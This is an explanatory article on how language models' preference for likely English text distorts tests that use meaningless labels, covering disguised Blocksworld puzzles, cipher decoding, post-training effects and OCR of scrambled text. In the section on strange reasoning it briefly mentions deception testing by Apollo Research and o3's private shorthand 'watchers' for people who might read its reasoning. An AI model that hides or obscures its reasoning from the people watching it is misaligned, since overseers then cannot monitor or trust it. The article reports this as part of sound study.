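# Why language models favour fluent English, and how this distorts tests built on meaningless tokens

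## What a test with meaningless tokens is and why researchers use one

A content-free test is a reasoning problem in which the names of things are nonsense or have nothing to do with the answer. For example, a puzzle about stacking blocks might become a puzzle about "grampling" and "chondering" objects, with every rule for grampling and chondering spelled out. Researchers give such tests to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because a model whose training text contained thousands of block puzzles might solve the ordinary version from memory. Without the familiar words, the model in principle has only the rules to work from.

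A language model is trained to continue human text, where words like "grample" rarely appear. A low score on a puzzle disguised with such words may therefore reflect weak reasoning or just the unfamiliar wording. To tell which is responsible, we need some idea of how a model handles text.

### How a language model handles text

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word or a single character. Common words are often single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) had to look for two tokens, "att" and "ack", when they traced the word "attack" through a model in *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*. A long random string is split into many more tokens.

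Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. After "she put the red block on the", the token "table" might get a probability of 40%, and the first piece of "grample" almost nothing. Multiplying these step-by-step probabilities gives the probability of a whole passage:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ given x₁) × … × P(xₙ given everything before it)

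Perplexity is this product raised to the power −1/n, which corrects for length. It measures how improbable a passage is under a model, so it is low for fluent text and high for gibberish. If a model gives every token in a passage a probability of 1/4, the perplexity is 4, the same as if there were four equally likely options at each step. If it gives every token a probability of 1/1000, the perplexity is 1000.

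A prior is the probability a model gives to a piece of text before taking the particular input into account. If a quiz offers the answers "table" and "grample", a model may favour "table" whatever the question is, because "table" is much more common in writing. For the model to choose "grample", the question then has to supply enough evidence to outweigh that preference.

These probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of human text, adjusting its internal numbers so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. They then train it further with human ratings, examples or rewards, a stage called post-training. Some models, called reasoning models, are post-trained to write out their working before they answer. This working can run to tens of thousands of tokens, all of which become part of the text the model uses to compute its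 next token.

### Why researchers remove the meaning

Disguised names are older than language models. In 1998 the computer scientist Drew McDermott put them into the International Planning Competition, a contest for programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. The programs were supposed to work on problems about any subject, and McDermott used the disguised names to check that they did.

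*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to language models. Its prompts state the rules of each puzzle, so a model could in principle work from the rules alone. But names like "pickup" and "truck" also connect to common knowledge about picking things up and driving trucks, so a correct plan might come from that knowledge instead. Renaming is meant to prevent this. A follow-up, *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023), states the underlying argument that reasoning "should be robust to name change".

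The same worry arises wherever a test overlaps with things people write about. In *Lomekwi*, Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026) studied whether models discover tools without prompting. They point out that a model trained on guides to the video game Minecraft will probably try combining wood and sticks, which would be little evidence of discovery. Linguists have a similar worry when they test whether models understand sentence patterns. A reader who has never met the verb in "she blicked him a dax" can still tell that he received something, because the sentence pattern carries that meaning. *CxMP* (2026), a grammar test, replaces the content words of its sentences with made-up ones to see whether models can recover meaning from the pattern alone.

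Researchers also use meaningless tokens to guard against contamination. Once a benchmark is on the internet, its questions and answers can end up in the training text of the next model, and a high score may then show only that the model has memorised them. One defence is to write new problems, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) did in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. Renaming the parts of an old problem takes less work, and it produces text that no model has been trained on in that exact form. This protection is temporary, because the renamed version goes online too. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) made a second renamed version from random strings in case the first had entered training data. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues go further and draw new labels for every run.

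Renaming the terms in a puzzle changes its wording but not its rules. A solver may still recognise the rules from a puzzle it has met before, translate the labels back, and solve the puzzle in those familiar terms. It is arguable whether this counts as reasoning or recall.

### Blocksworld

Researchers in this literature most often disguise Blocksworld, a standard puzzle in planning research. Blocks stand on a table, singly or in towers, and one hand moves them one at a time until they match a goal. A block is "clear" when nothing sits on top of it and the hand is not holding it. Each of the four possible actions has conditions that must hold beforehand and effects that follow.

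| Action | Must be true beforehand | Becomes true | Stops being true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty |
| Put down X | the hand holds X | X is on the table; X is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds X |
| Stack X on Y | the hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds X; Y is clear |
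| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | the hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty |

"Pick up" applies only to a block on the table, and "unstack" only to a block on another block.

Kharlapenko and colleagues give models a worked example with three blocks. A and B stand on the table, C sits on A, and the hand that moves the blocks is empty. The goal is a tower with C at the bottom, A in the middle and B on top. The hand cannot lift A while C is on it, so it first moves C to the table. Then it puts A on C, and B on A. This takes six actions, the fewest possible, because all three blocks have to move, and each move takes one action to lift the block and another to release it.

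### One puzzle in six vocabularies

Here is the same problem with different labels, except that the blocks keep their names. "On C A" means C is on A, and "stack A C" means the hand puts A on C.

| Kind of label | Start | Goal | Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | on-table A, on-table B, clear B, clear C, hand-empty, on C A | on A C, on B A | unstack C A; put-down C; pick-up A; stack A C; pick-up B; stack B A |
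| Misleading dictionary words | planet A, planet B, province B, province C, harmony, craves C A | craves A C, craves B A | feast C A; succumb C; attack A; overcome A C; attack B; overcome B A |
| Random strings | oxtslo A, oxtslo B, adohre B, adohre C, jqlyol, gszswg C A | gszswg A C, gszswg B A | xavirm C A; jchntg C; tltezi A; deesdu A C; tltezi B; deesdu B A |
| Pseudowords | morkled A, morkled B, thristy B, thristy C, plimmish, vexates C A | vexates A C, vexates B A | sprill C A; grample C; flixate A; chonder A C; flixate B; chonder B A |
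| Placeholders | pred1 A, pred1 B, pred3 B, pred3 C, pred5, pred7 C A | pred7 A C, pred7 B A | act4 C A; act2 C; act1 A; act3 A C; act1 B; act3 B A |
| Single letters | w A, w B, j B, j C, v, q C A | q A C, q B A | z C A; x C; k A; m A C; k B; m B A |

The dictionary words come from Mystery Blocksworld, the disguise included in PlanBench. The random strings and the pseudowords, which are pronounceable made-up words, come from further disguises by Kharlapenko and colleagues. Placeholders are generic numbered names. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) uses "pred7" for "on" and "act3" for "stack". The letters are arbitrary but must be distinct.

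A reader can check the disguised plan without thinking of blocks. In the dictionary words, "pain C" stands for the hand holding C. The rules allow "feast C A" if craves C A, province C and harmony hold, and all three are on the starting list. The action deletes them and adds pain C and province A. Next comes "succumb C", which needs pain C, deletes it, and adds planet C, province C and harmony. Now "attack A" is allowed, since it needs planet A, province A and harmony. The remaining actions can be checked the same way until both goal facts are present.

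This works for any renaming that gives each thing its own name and uses that name consistently. Checking a plan means checking whether each action's conditions are among the current facts, and whether the goal facts are present at the end. Both checks depend only on which names match. A consistent renaming doesn't change that, so a plan solves the original puzzle exactly when the renamed plan solves the renamed puzzle. The number of solutions and the length of the shortest one also stay the same, so a conventional planning program has the same problem to solve in either version.

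### The assumption, and two ways it can fail

A content-free test also requires that changing the names changes nothing else about the task for a language model, which logic alone does not guarantee. Debnath and colleagues reason that renaming preserves every condition, effect and goal, as well as the length of the shortest plan, so they attribute any change in a model's success to how easily it can interpret the vocabulary.

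That inference is sound as far as it goes, because if only the words changed, the words are responsible for the change in score. But they can produce the same score in different ways. The model may have been relying on the familiar names to plan, which is what the tester hopes to find out. The new names may instead have pushed it towards a wrong answer, or it may have had a good plan and garbled the labels.

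Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues say a label should be meaningless enough to evoke no associations, but also simple enough for a model to track and reproduce.

**The label can suggest a meaning.** "Attack", "succumb" and "overcome" all relate to fighting, and in ordinary writing a person succumbs after an attack. In the six-step plan above, "succumb" comes before "attack" and only means putting a block on the table. A model's probabilities reflect ordinary usage, so they may favour an order of actions that the rules forbid. Pseudowords suggest less, but they can still resemble real words. "Thristy" is "thirsty" with two letters swapped, and "vexates" begins with "vex". *CxMP* notes that its pseudowords may share letters with the words they replace and so give weak clues to them, which means a suggestive label can raise a score as well as lower it.

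Test designers can filter for this. Klein-Seetharaman and colleagues reject any candidate pseudoword that begins or ends with a four-letter real word. They also assign labels at random in every run, so that a label's associations don't favour the same object each time. Over many runs, this should prevent a consistent bias towards one answer, but the associations may still distort the result of any single run, and random assignment doesn't make a label easier to copy.

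**The label is hard to read and copy.** In their random-string version, Valmeekam and colleagues rename the action "stack" to "j4gv801gnu2it0yj". The solver has to tell that string apart from eight others like it and reproduce all sixteen characters every time it uses the action. One wrong character can make an otherwise correct plan fail, because plan checkers are strict about names. Debnath and colleagues, for example, fail a plan if it uses an action name that isn't in the renamed puzzle.

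Small error rates add up, particularly for a reasoning model that repeats the labels throughout its working. Suppose, for illustration, that a model copies a label correctly 99.9% of the time and that its errors are independent. The chance of it making 500 copies without an error is about 61% (0.999⁵⁰⁰). Some errors would make the final answer wrong, and a tester who looked only at the final score could mistake them for failures of planning.

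It is hard to find labels that are both easy to copy and free of associations, because those that are easy to copy usually resemble words. Placeholders and single letters are attempts at a compromise, but the numbers in "act1" and "act2" suggest an order that the puzzle may not have, and single letters provide only 26 labels.

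## How training makes likely English sentences the default output

Pretraining gives a language model an estimate of how probable any stretch of text is, and this estimate affects its output on every task, even when probability is irrelevant. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that this explains a range of odd mistakes. (Autoregression means predicting each token from the ones before it.) They compared the mistakes to human back pain, which comes partly from walking upright in a body that evolved for four legs. A model that decodes a cipher or reverses a list is likewise using mechanisms that developed for predicting text. They predicted that it would do better when the right answer was a likely piece of text.

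### Weighing the input against a prior

Suppose a model has to decode a secret message. Of all the sentences it could write, it should write the one that is most probable given the message. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, splits that quantity in two:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(input | answer) × P(answer)

The bar means "given" and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(answer) is the prior. P(input | answer), the fit, is how probable this message would be if that answer were correct.

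The prior should not affect the answer when decoding a cipher. Exactly one sentence produces a given message, so that sentence has a fit of 1 and every other sentence has a fit of 0, which stays 0 when multiplied by any prior. But a neural network learns the cipher from examples and seldom learns fits of exactly 0. If a wrong sentence has even a tiny fit, a high enough prior can make it score higher than the right one.

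Rot-13 is a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, so "own" becomes "bja" and "owl" becomes "bjy". In this example, a message ends in "bjy", and the correct decoding is "Are they now building a bridge of their owl?" The figures below are invented.

| Candidate ending | Prior | Fit, hasty decoding | Prior × fit | Fit, careful decoding | Prior × fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "their own?" (wrong) | 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻¹⁷ |
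| "their owl?" (correct) | 10⁻¹⁴ | 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.9 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

The familiar sentence starts out a million times more probable than the correct one. With hasty decoding, the message fits the correct sentence 90,000 times better, which isn't enough to close the gap, so the familiar sentence remains about 11 times more probable. Careful decoding lowers the familiar sentence's fit to one in a billion, which makes the correct sentence 900 times more probable. The correct sentence becomes the more probable one when the familiar sentence's fit drops below about one in a million.

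The account predicts that when a model can't do a task reliably, its output will drift towards what people usually write. It doesn't imply that models are unable to write strange text.

McCoy and colleagues argue that the problem has the structure of a prior multiplied by a fit, so a system that solves it imperfectly should make the errors the formula describes. They don't claim that a model calculates the two and multiplies them. In an actual model, the prior and the fit compete one token at a time. After "building a bridge of their", human text nearly always continues with "own", and the evidence from the letters "bjy" has to outweigh that expectation.

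Input that carries no evidence isolates a model's prior. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of lowercase letters and asked which of 26 possible shifts had produced each one. A random string is equally probable under every shift, so a model with a uniform prior would give each shift about 4%. In logarithms, Bayes' rule is a sum of prior and fit. Since the fit is the same for every shift, any unevenness in the model's probabilities must come from the prior.

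Each of the three models had its own clear preferences. Two of Google's Gemma models concentrated on a few shifts, mostly small ones, and the larger model strongly favoured a single shift. Cheng and colleagues suggest that this may reflect the traditional Caesar cipher, which uses a shift of 3. Meta's Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts. Like McCoy's group, Cheng's group treats the formula as a description of behaviour and makes no claim about what happens inside the model. We also can't infer from a small model's preference among 26 numbers how strongly a large model prefers ordinary sentences. But the result shows that a model can favour an answer when the question gives it no reason to, and researchers who estimate this preference can try to subtract it, a correction known as calibration.

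### The cipher experiments

McCoy and colleagues tested the account on sentences that differed in how likely they were but took the same steps to decode. They started with 100 sentences from the news site Global Voices. To make a less likely set, they had another language model replace some of the words with improbable ones that had the same number of letters and tokens. To make the least likely set, they shuffled the words of those altered sentences, leaving the first and last in place. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They encoded all three sets in rot-13 and checked that the encoded messages were about equally improbable, so that any difference in scores would have to come from the decoded sentences.

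GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, decoded 51% of the likely sentences and 13% of the least likely ones. The same pattern held when it restored reversed lists of words to their original order (97% against 53%) and translated Pig Latin into English (83% against 28%). The low scores probably don't arise because GPT-4 receives text as tokens rather than individual letters. It spelled 999 of 1,000 single-token words correctly, and any trouble with letters would affect ordinary sentences too.

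The mistakes are better evidence than the scores. In a further test, the researchers changed one word in each ordinary sentence to a similarly spelled word that made little sense there. GPT-4 wrote the original word more often than the substitute, which was the correct answer. It wrote "own" for "owl", "others" for "otters" and "big" for "beige". If the model were merely bad at ciphers, its wrong letters would follow no pattern, and many of its errors would not be words.

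GPT-4's output strayed further from the message when it could barely decode the cipher. It decoded 82% of ordinary sentences with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2, which is no harder but much rarer in online text. With a shift of 10, it sometimes produced famous quotations unrelated to the message. For example, it decoded a sentence about a doctor of humanities who founded a university as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". In terms of the formula, almost every candidate fitted the message equally badly, so GPT-4 produced the one with the highest prior.

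General word frequency does not explain every error. With a shift of 2, GPT-4 decoded "decision" as "decryption", a much rarer word. McCoy and colleagues attribute this to the instructions, which mentioned ciphers and decoding. The prior depends on the whole prompt, so words like "attacking" and "succumbing" in a puzzle also affect which outputs are likely.

They also reversed the task and had GPT-4 encode English sentences into rot-13, so the output was always gibberish and only the input varied. GPT-4 encoded 21% of the likely sentences correctly and 11% of the least likely, a smaller gap than in decoding. They had expected this because a rare input should matter mainly when the model needs to have seen that particular text before, whereas a rare output is at a disadvantage whenever the model is uncertain about the answer. If the same holds for planning puzzles, a model should read rules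 about "grampling" more easily than it writes a plan that uses the word.

### Reasoning models and nonsense answers

GPT-4 had to answer more or less directly. A reasoning model can decode a message letter by letter before answering, which should make wrong sentences fit less well, as careful decoding did in the invented example. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated several of the tests on o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model. The model decoded 92% of the most likely sentences and 47% of the least likely. Both results are far better than GPT-4's, but accuracy still depends on how likely the sentence is.

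On all four tasks in that comparison, o1-preview also tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely, and it used more on rare ciphers. It did about equally well with shifts of 12 and 13 on likely sentences, but on less likely ones it was less accurate with the rare shift of 12. So the extra working largely made up for a rare cipher, except when the answer was also unlikely.

McCoy and colleagues offer two explanations for the remaining effect. The model's working is itself generated text, so each step may drift towards likely text. And if the model in effect chooses among several lines of working, it may favour one because its final answer looks plausible.

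Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, used messages stranger than shuffled sentences. Half were English words and half were nonsense such as "rakibo zlmqwe". The researchers told the model the shift each time. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, had the following decoding scores.

| Shift | English words | Nonsense words |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
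| 9 | 68% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to memorisation, since a model may have learned what common words look like after a shift of 3. That is plausible, but it is less convincing for a shift of 9, which people rarely use. A general preference for real words seems to me the likelier explanation there. With only 25 messages of each kind, though, the exact percentages don't mean much. Nonsense words also tend to split into more tokens, which gives the model more chances to make a mistake.

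Their notes on reasoning models are anecdotal. QwQ-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, repeatedly wrote that the nonsense it had decoded didn't look like words, and it ran out of tokens before giving an answer. They could try only one message on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from another Chinese company. It reached the right answer, but only after a long chain of reasoning that repeatedly said the result "does not make sense in English". This is a sensible objection to most decoded messages, because people usually encode sentences, and it is a handicap only in tests where the correct answer is gibberish.

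All of these models are now far behind the best ones, so their scores don't show what a model of late 2026 can decode. Such a model can probably decode a short rot-13 message easily. The prediction applies to tasks hard enough to produce errors, and those errors should tend towards likely English sentences.

### What post-training adds

McCoy and colleagues left post-training out of their account, reasoning that pretraining is much longer and probably shapes a model more. This is a large omission for chatbots and reasoning models, because developers use post-training to change what a model is likely to write.

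Some of the original prior survives by design. Developers often penalise a model during post-training for moving too far from its original probabilities. If training finds the best trade-off between this penalty and the reward, the result is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(reward/β)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The old probability is still there as a factor, and the prior is part of it.

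Human raters may strengthen the preference for likely English if they give slightly higher marks to text that sounds familiar, whatever its other merits, a tendency researchers call typicality bias. If this bonus equals α times the logarithm of the prior, it raises the prior to the power 1 + α/β, where β is the strength of the penalty. If α is half of β, for example, the power is 1.5, and a sentence that began a million times more probable than its rival becomes a billion times more probable, before any reward for being correct. A small bonus can therefore have a large effect, particularly if the penalty is weak. These figures are again invented, and the real size of the bonus has to be measured.

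Researchers have more directly measured the language that models produce. Chatbots overuse certain words, and earlier studies, mostly of scientific English, linked this to training on human preferences. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (2026) introduces a score for how much of a shift in word use comes from that stage of training. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares generated text with New York Times articles and finds that newer models, which developers have tuned to follow instructions, use less varied grammar and especially less varied vocabulary than older models without that tuning. The older and newer models also differ in other ways, so the tuning may not be the only cause.

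Less variety fits the idea that post-training sharpens the prior, but the overused words fit it less well. If a chatbot writes a word far more often than people do, raters can't have been pulling its use of that word towards the average of human writing, and they seem instead to have given the model habits of its own.

Developers also reward readability on purpose. When DeepSeek trained R1 with rewards for correct answers, the model began to mix languages in its working. The company added a reward for the share of words in the working that were in the intended language, and reported that this made the model slightly worse at its tasks. This suggests that a model rewarded only for its answers does not always arrive at readable working in one language, and that developers sometimes have to give up some performance to get it.

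### Why English in particular

Models drift towards likely English sentences because of the text developers train them on. Bayes' rule doesn't favour English, so a model trained mostly on Finnish should drift towards likely Finnish sentences. *Benchmarking Concept-Spilling Across Languages in LLMs* (Badanin, Dzenhaliou and Schlag, 2026) reports that English made up almost 90% of the training text of Llama 2, a widely used model from Meta. The paper also cites research finding that multilingual models make key decisions in internal representations that lie closest to English, whatever language the user writes in.

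Their own experiment tests whether English meanings appear in other languages. The French word "cravate" means a necktie. In English, "tie" can also mean a cord or the act of fastening. A model may write a grammatical French sentence in which somebody fastens trees together with "cravates", giving the French word the English word's range of meanings.

Badanin and colleagues took 100 English words with many meanings, had GPT-4o translate them into nine languages, and asked 16 models for exactly five meanings of each translated word. Another model checked the answers against dictionaries of the target language. It rejected 20% of the meanings from the best model, Apertus-70B, and 41% from the worst, a small version of Llama 3.1. In a follow-up check, English dictionaries supported about 70% of the rejected meanings.

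The design makes such errors more frequent than in normal use, because a model may have to invent meanings for words that have fewer than five, and because the researchers picked words for their many English senses. The percentages are therefore best for comparing models. The 70% figure is more interesting here because it indicates what models draw on when they run out of correct answers.

A newer model, GPT-5.1, does something similar with whole texts. In *Rashid* (2026), a study of how models learn languages from a prompt, researchers replaced the letters of texts in several languages according to a secret scheme. They asked GPT-5.1 to guess the language, work out the scheme, decode the text and translate it into English. It consistently guessed English when the text was in Hindi, Telugu, Turkish or French, but often guessed correctly when it was in Polish.

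English is a reasonable first guess, since most ciphers posted online presumably hide English and the request itself mentioned English. But the guess barely changed across four quite different languages, as one would expect if the model had a strong prior and couldn't use the evidence. The Polish result shows that evidence can sometimes override the prior. For tests with meaningless labels, the language matters less than how far the labels are from anything people write, since "Xavirm" is as improbable in French as it is in English.

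### Strange working and dense prose

Some evidence, mostly from reasoning models, also contradicts the idea that models settle into fluent text. If only the final answer is rewarded, the reasoning doesn't have to resemble human writing. Reasoning by OpenAI's o3 included runs such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions", and in some tests the word "overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times more often than in older web text. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in non-Latin script, up from 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in the surrounding English sentences.

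One explanation for odd wording in a model's reasoning is that reinforcement learning typically makes every token of a successful attempt slightly more likely, including tokens that contributed nothing. If a model repeats a word before reaching a correct answer, training may reinforce the repetition along with the reasoning. Researchers at Meta reported that gibberish usually becomes rarer early in training, because it tends to lower the reward, but can increase later if some attempts containing it succeed. Other oddities look more like private shorthand, such as o3's use of "watchers" for people who might be reading its reasoning.

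People who study these transcripts disagree about how typical they are. Some argue that developers whose models write tidy working have probably trained the working itself, either directly or by starting from the tidy working of earlier models, so those models can't be used to show what rewarding answers alone would produce. Others reply that models from many different developers write working close to ordinary English, including some more capable than o3, and that o3's style may be due more to an unlucky start. The most extreme repetition in o3 also seems to have appeared during its later safety training. Since developers publish few details about how they train the working, neither side can rule out the other's explanation.

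Text meant for users has also become stranger, though less so. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected English conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models, nine of them at or near the frontier. They counted constructions that people find hard to process, such as long stacks of nouns, nouns used as verbs ("calendar it"), and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living one. All nine of the stronger models used more of these inanimate subjects and more rare word sequences than human writers did.

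For a second comparison, they translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but changes the wording. Many of the difficult constructions became rarer, so there was a plainer way to say the same thing. Some of the drop must come from the translation software, which tends to replace unusual phrasing whoever wrote it. But text from the Llama models changed much less, so the software can't account for the whole drop.

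Olmo, an open model, offers the most useful comparison for the question of training because it comes in three versions: one with only the first stage of training, one tuned to follow instructions, and one trained to reason. Compared with the translated texts, its word sequences became rarer at each step. In essays, the first two versions stayed close to student writing, while the reasoning version resembled the frontier models.

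Clark and colleagues suspect that developers' rewards favour packing information into few tokens. To test whether such a pressure could change grammar, they trained a small model to turn records of events into English sentences and penalised it for length. Each sentence had a longer and a shorter form that were equally correct, such as with or without an optional "that". People use both, depending on the context. When the model wasn't also penalised for moving away from its original probabilities, it chose the shorter form over 98% of the time for the pairs with "that", however small the length penalty was. Adding this second penalty made the shift more gradual. The preference for shorter forms spread to uses of "that" not in the training, but to only one of four unrelated constructions. The experiment shows that a length penalty can change a small model's grammar, but leaves open how much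 of the frontier models' style this explains. The trend can also reverse, as Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer difficult constructions than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons.

Fluent English is only loosely a language model's default. The default is whatever the model's whole training has made likely in the context at hand. After the first training, that is close to ordinary human text. Post-training can narrow it, make it denser or, in the working of some reasoning models, push it far from anything a person would write. Even these odd passages consist mostly of real words, and there is no reason to think that a habit of writing "overshadow" makes a model more likely to write "grample". Word counts from human text may therefore be a good guide to how unusual a label is for a model fresh from its first training, but a poor guide for a reasoning model, because the model's own probabilities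 determine which outputs compete with the correct answer.

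## What models write when the correct output is not normal language

In a disguised puzzle, a model has to find a plan and write it in strange words, so a wrong answer has at least two possible causes. But copying text from an image involves no planning. If a page shows "ayreadl", that is the correct output, and a model that writes "already" has replaced the printed word with a more likely one.

### Reading nonsense from images

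Optical character recognition (OCR) programs turn pictures of text into text. Traditional OCR programs find the lines on a page and work out the characters in each line. Many newer systems are vision-language models, which connect an image encoder to a language model that writes the transcription token by token. In terms of Bayes' rule, the language model supplies the prior, and the image determines how well each possible transcription fits.

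To save space, DeepSeek's vision-language model DeepSeek-OCR condenses a page into as few as 64 "vision tokens", which are numerical summaries of the image, and reconstructs the text from them. In *Visual Merit or Linguistic Crutch?*, Liang, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how much this reconstruction depends on the text being ordinary. They altered the words on 112 English pages and typeset the results as clean images, so the altered words were as sharp as the originals. The table gives precision, roughly the share of the model's output that matches the page. Of the three modes, Tiny uses the fewest vision tokens and Base the most.

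| Text on the page | Tiny | Small | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary English | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Two letters swapped in 5% of words | 84% | 92% | 95% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | 78% | 88% | 94% |
| All letters shuffled in 10% of words | 77% | 87% | 94% |
| Random strings of 2–10 letters throughout | 20% | 42% | 62% |

The researchers also shuffled the letters in 5% of words, but the paper's detailed results for that test duplicate those for 10%, so its averages are hard to trust.

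The drops in the middle rows look small because most of the words on those pages were still normal. Suppose precision counts whole words and the unaltered words were as easy to read as before. If Tiny mode got every altered word wrong, its precision at 10% would fall from 88% to about 79%. It fell slightly further, so Tiny mode probably misread nearly all of the altered words. By the same reasoning, Base mode copied more than half of them correctly.

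The model's mistakes often turned nonsense into English. It read "ayreadl" as "already", and "eepetadr", a scrambled "repeated", as "expected", which also fits the sentence "it won't all be ... here". But on fully random text, it turned "qUtjpy" into "u'qtippy", which is easier to pronounce but still isn't a word. A prior for English words seems to matter most when the text is close to a real word.

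### How much of this is blurred vision?

Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the accuracy in the compressed modes comes from guessing with the help of language. However, the drop from about 90% to 20% is for Tiny mode only, and precision on random text triples when the model gets more visual detail. Tiny mode uses so few vision tokens that the encoder may have lost the shapes of some letters. Someone with poor eyesight can fill such gaps in an English sentence but not in a random string. The drop therefore shows how much the model needs context to read, but not that it ignored letters it could see.

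Random strings in mixed case are also somewhat harder for any reader, since "o" and "O" differ only in size. This can't explain much of the drop, because PaddleOCR, a traditional program, still scored 90% on the random pages, against 94% on ordinary ones. But PaddleOCR doesn't compress the page as DeepSeek-OCR does, so its score shows that the original image was legible, but not how much detail survived compression. Other systems built around language models varied widely. The largest version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL fell from 99% to 57%, while the 3-billion-parameter MonkeyOCR fell only from 97% to 80%.

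In the Bayesian account, a model with blurred vision has to guess because several readings fit the image about equally well, and its prior decides between them. It reads a blurred "ayreadl" as "already", rather than as another string of similar shape, because it expects English. Poor vision and the prior usually both contribute, and an experiment has to separate them to show which matters more.

In *When Semantics Mislead Vision*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) edited photographs of signs, changing "MOTEL" to "MMOTEL" and "PULL" to "PULLa", and models still gave the original words. They also built a benchmark of 1,730 examples, focused on isolated numbers, incomplete words and rare strings. People scored 96.8 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 45.3. These scores don't separate the effect of a preference for normal English from the difficulty of seeing the text, because the researchers also favoured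 text that was faint, partly hidden or in unusual fonts, and they had no matching set of ordinary words that were equally hard to see.

A language model processes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer gives different parts of the input different amounts of weight, called attention. In two models, the researchers found that layers that gave more attention to the part of the image containing the text tended to favour the wrong answer less, with correlations between −0.68 and −0.80. They used this to build a fix that needs no retraining. ZoomText first uses the model's attention to estimate where the text is. Grounded Layer Correction then finds the layer that attends most to that area and mixes its internal state into the final layer's, with a weight of 10%.

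The remedy raised the benchmark score of a small Qwen2.5-VL from 48.3 to 53.8 and that of Mini-Monkey from 46.5 to 50.6, but it barely helped LLaVA-NeXT, which was already worse at reading text. It made Qwen2.5-VL about a third slower. Asking that model to check its answer against the image again added only 0.2 points. The gains suggest that some correct readings are present in the middle of a model and lost before the output, which blurred vision can't explain. Most of the gap to human readers remained, though, and raising the remedy's weight to 80% reduced the Qwen score to 27.2.

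### Scrambling letters and scrambling words

*Reading or Guessing?* (Karamolegkou, Angleraud and colleagues, 2026) compared five vision-language models with two traditional programs on typeset pages of Ancient Greek and Arabic. The researchers scrambled either the order of the words or the letters within words, from 5% of the words up to complete scrambling. As they scrambled more of the Greek letters, errors rose much faster for the vision-language models than for the traditional programs. The table shows how many percentage points complete scrambling added to the share of characters each system got wrong, taking the median over pages or paragraphs.

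| System | Greek, word order | Greek, letters | Arabic, word order | Arabic, letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesseract (traditional) | −0.01 | 6.05 | −0.38 | 5.65 |
| Kraken (traditional) | 0.05 | 2.79 | 0.00 | 2.53 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 0.20 | 12.61 | 0.00 | 14.26 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 0.17 | 12.62 | 1.65 | 23.56 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 0.35 | 42.45 | 1.02 | 26.24 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.62 | 17.09 | 0.79 | 11.32 |
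| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.44 | 16.85 | 1.24 | 10.55 |

The models copied meaningless, scrambled sequences of real words almost as well as normal sentences, so the trouble comes mainly from unfamiliar spelling. Liang and colleagues found something similar when they made absurd substitutions, such as "breadboxed" for "published". Precision fell by 11 points in Tiny mode but by less than one point in Base mode. These results suggest that copying the labels in a puzzle disguised with dictionary words should be fairly easy, though the words may still affect the planning.

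The letter results are consistent with models correcting strange words into real ones, but Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that the models may also just be worse at handling unfamiliar sequences. To investigate, they took ordinary scans and measured how much each token in a transcription depended on the image:

image gain = log P(token given the image and the text so far) − log P(token given the text so far)

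A gain of zero means the model would have been just as likely to write the token without seeing the page. When olmOCR replaced a Greek word with a different one, the median gain was 0.17, so the image made the wrong token only about 1.2 times as likely. For Qwen3-VL-8B the median was 1.97, or about seven times as likely. So olmOCR was mostly predicting from the text, while Qwen was misreading something on the page. This difference did not recur in Arabic, and the method worked on only three of the five models.

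In principle, giving the image more weight should prevent guesses of the first kind. The researchers tried M3ID, a method that favours tokens the image makes more likely. It reduced the two Qwen models' errors in Greek by one to two points, but increased them in Arabic by three to eight. Expectations about language also help models read, so weakening them can remove good guesses along with bad ones.

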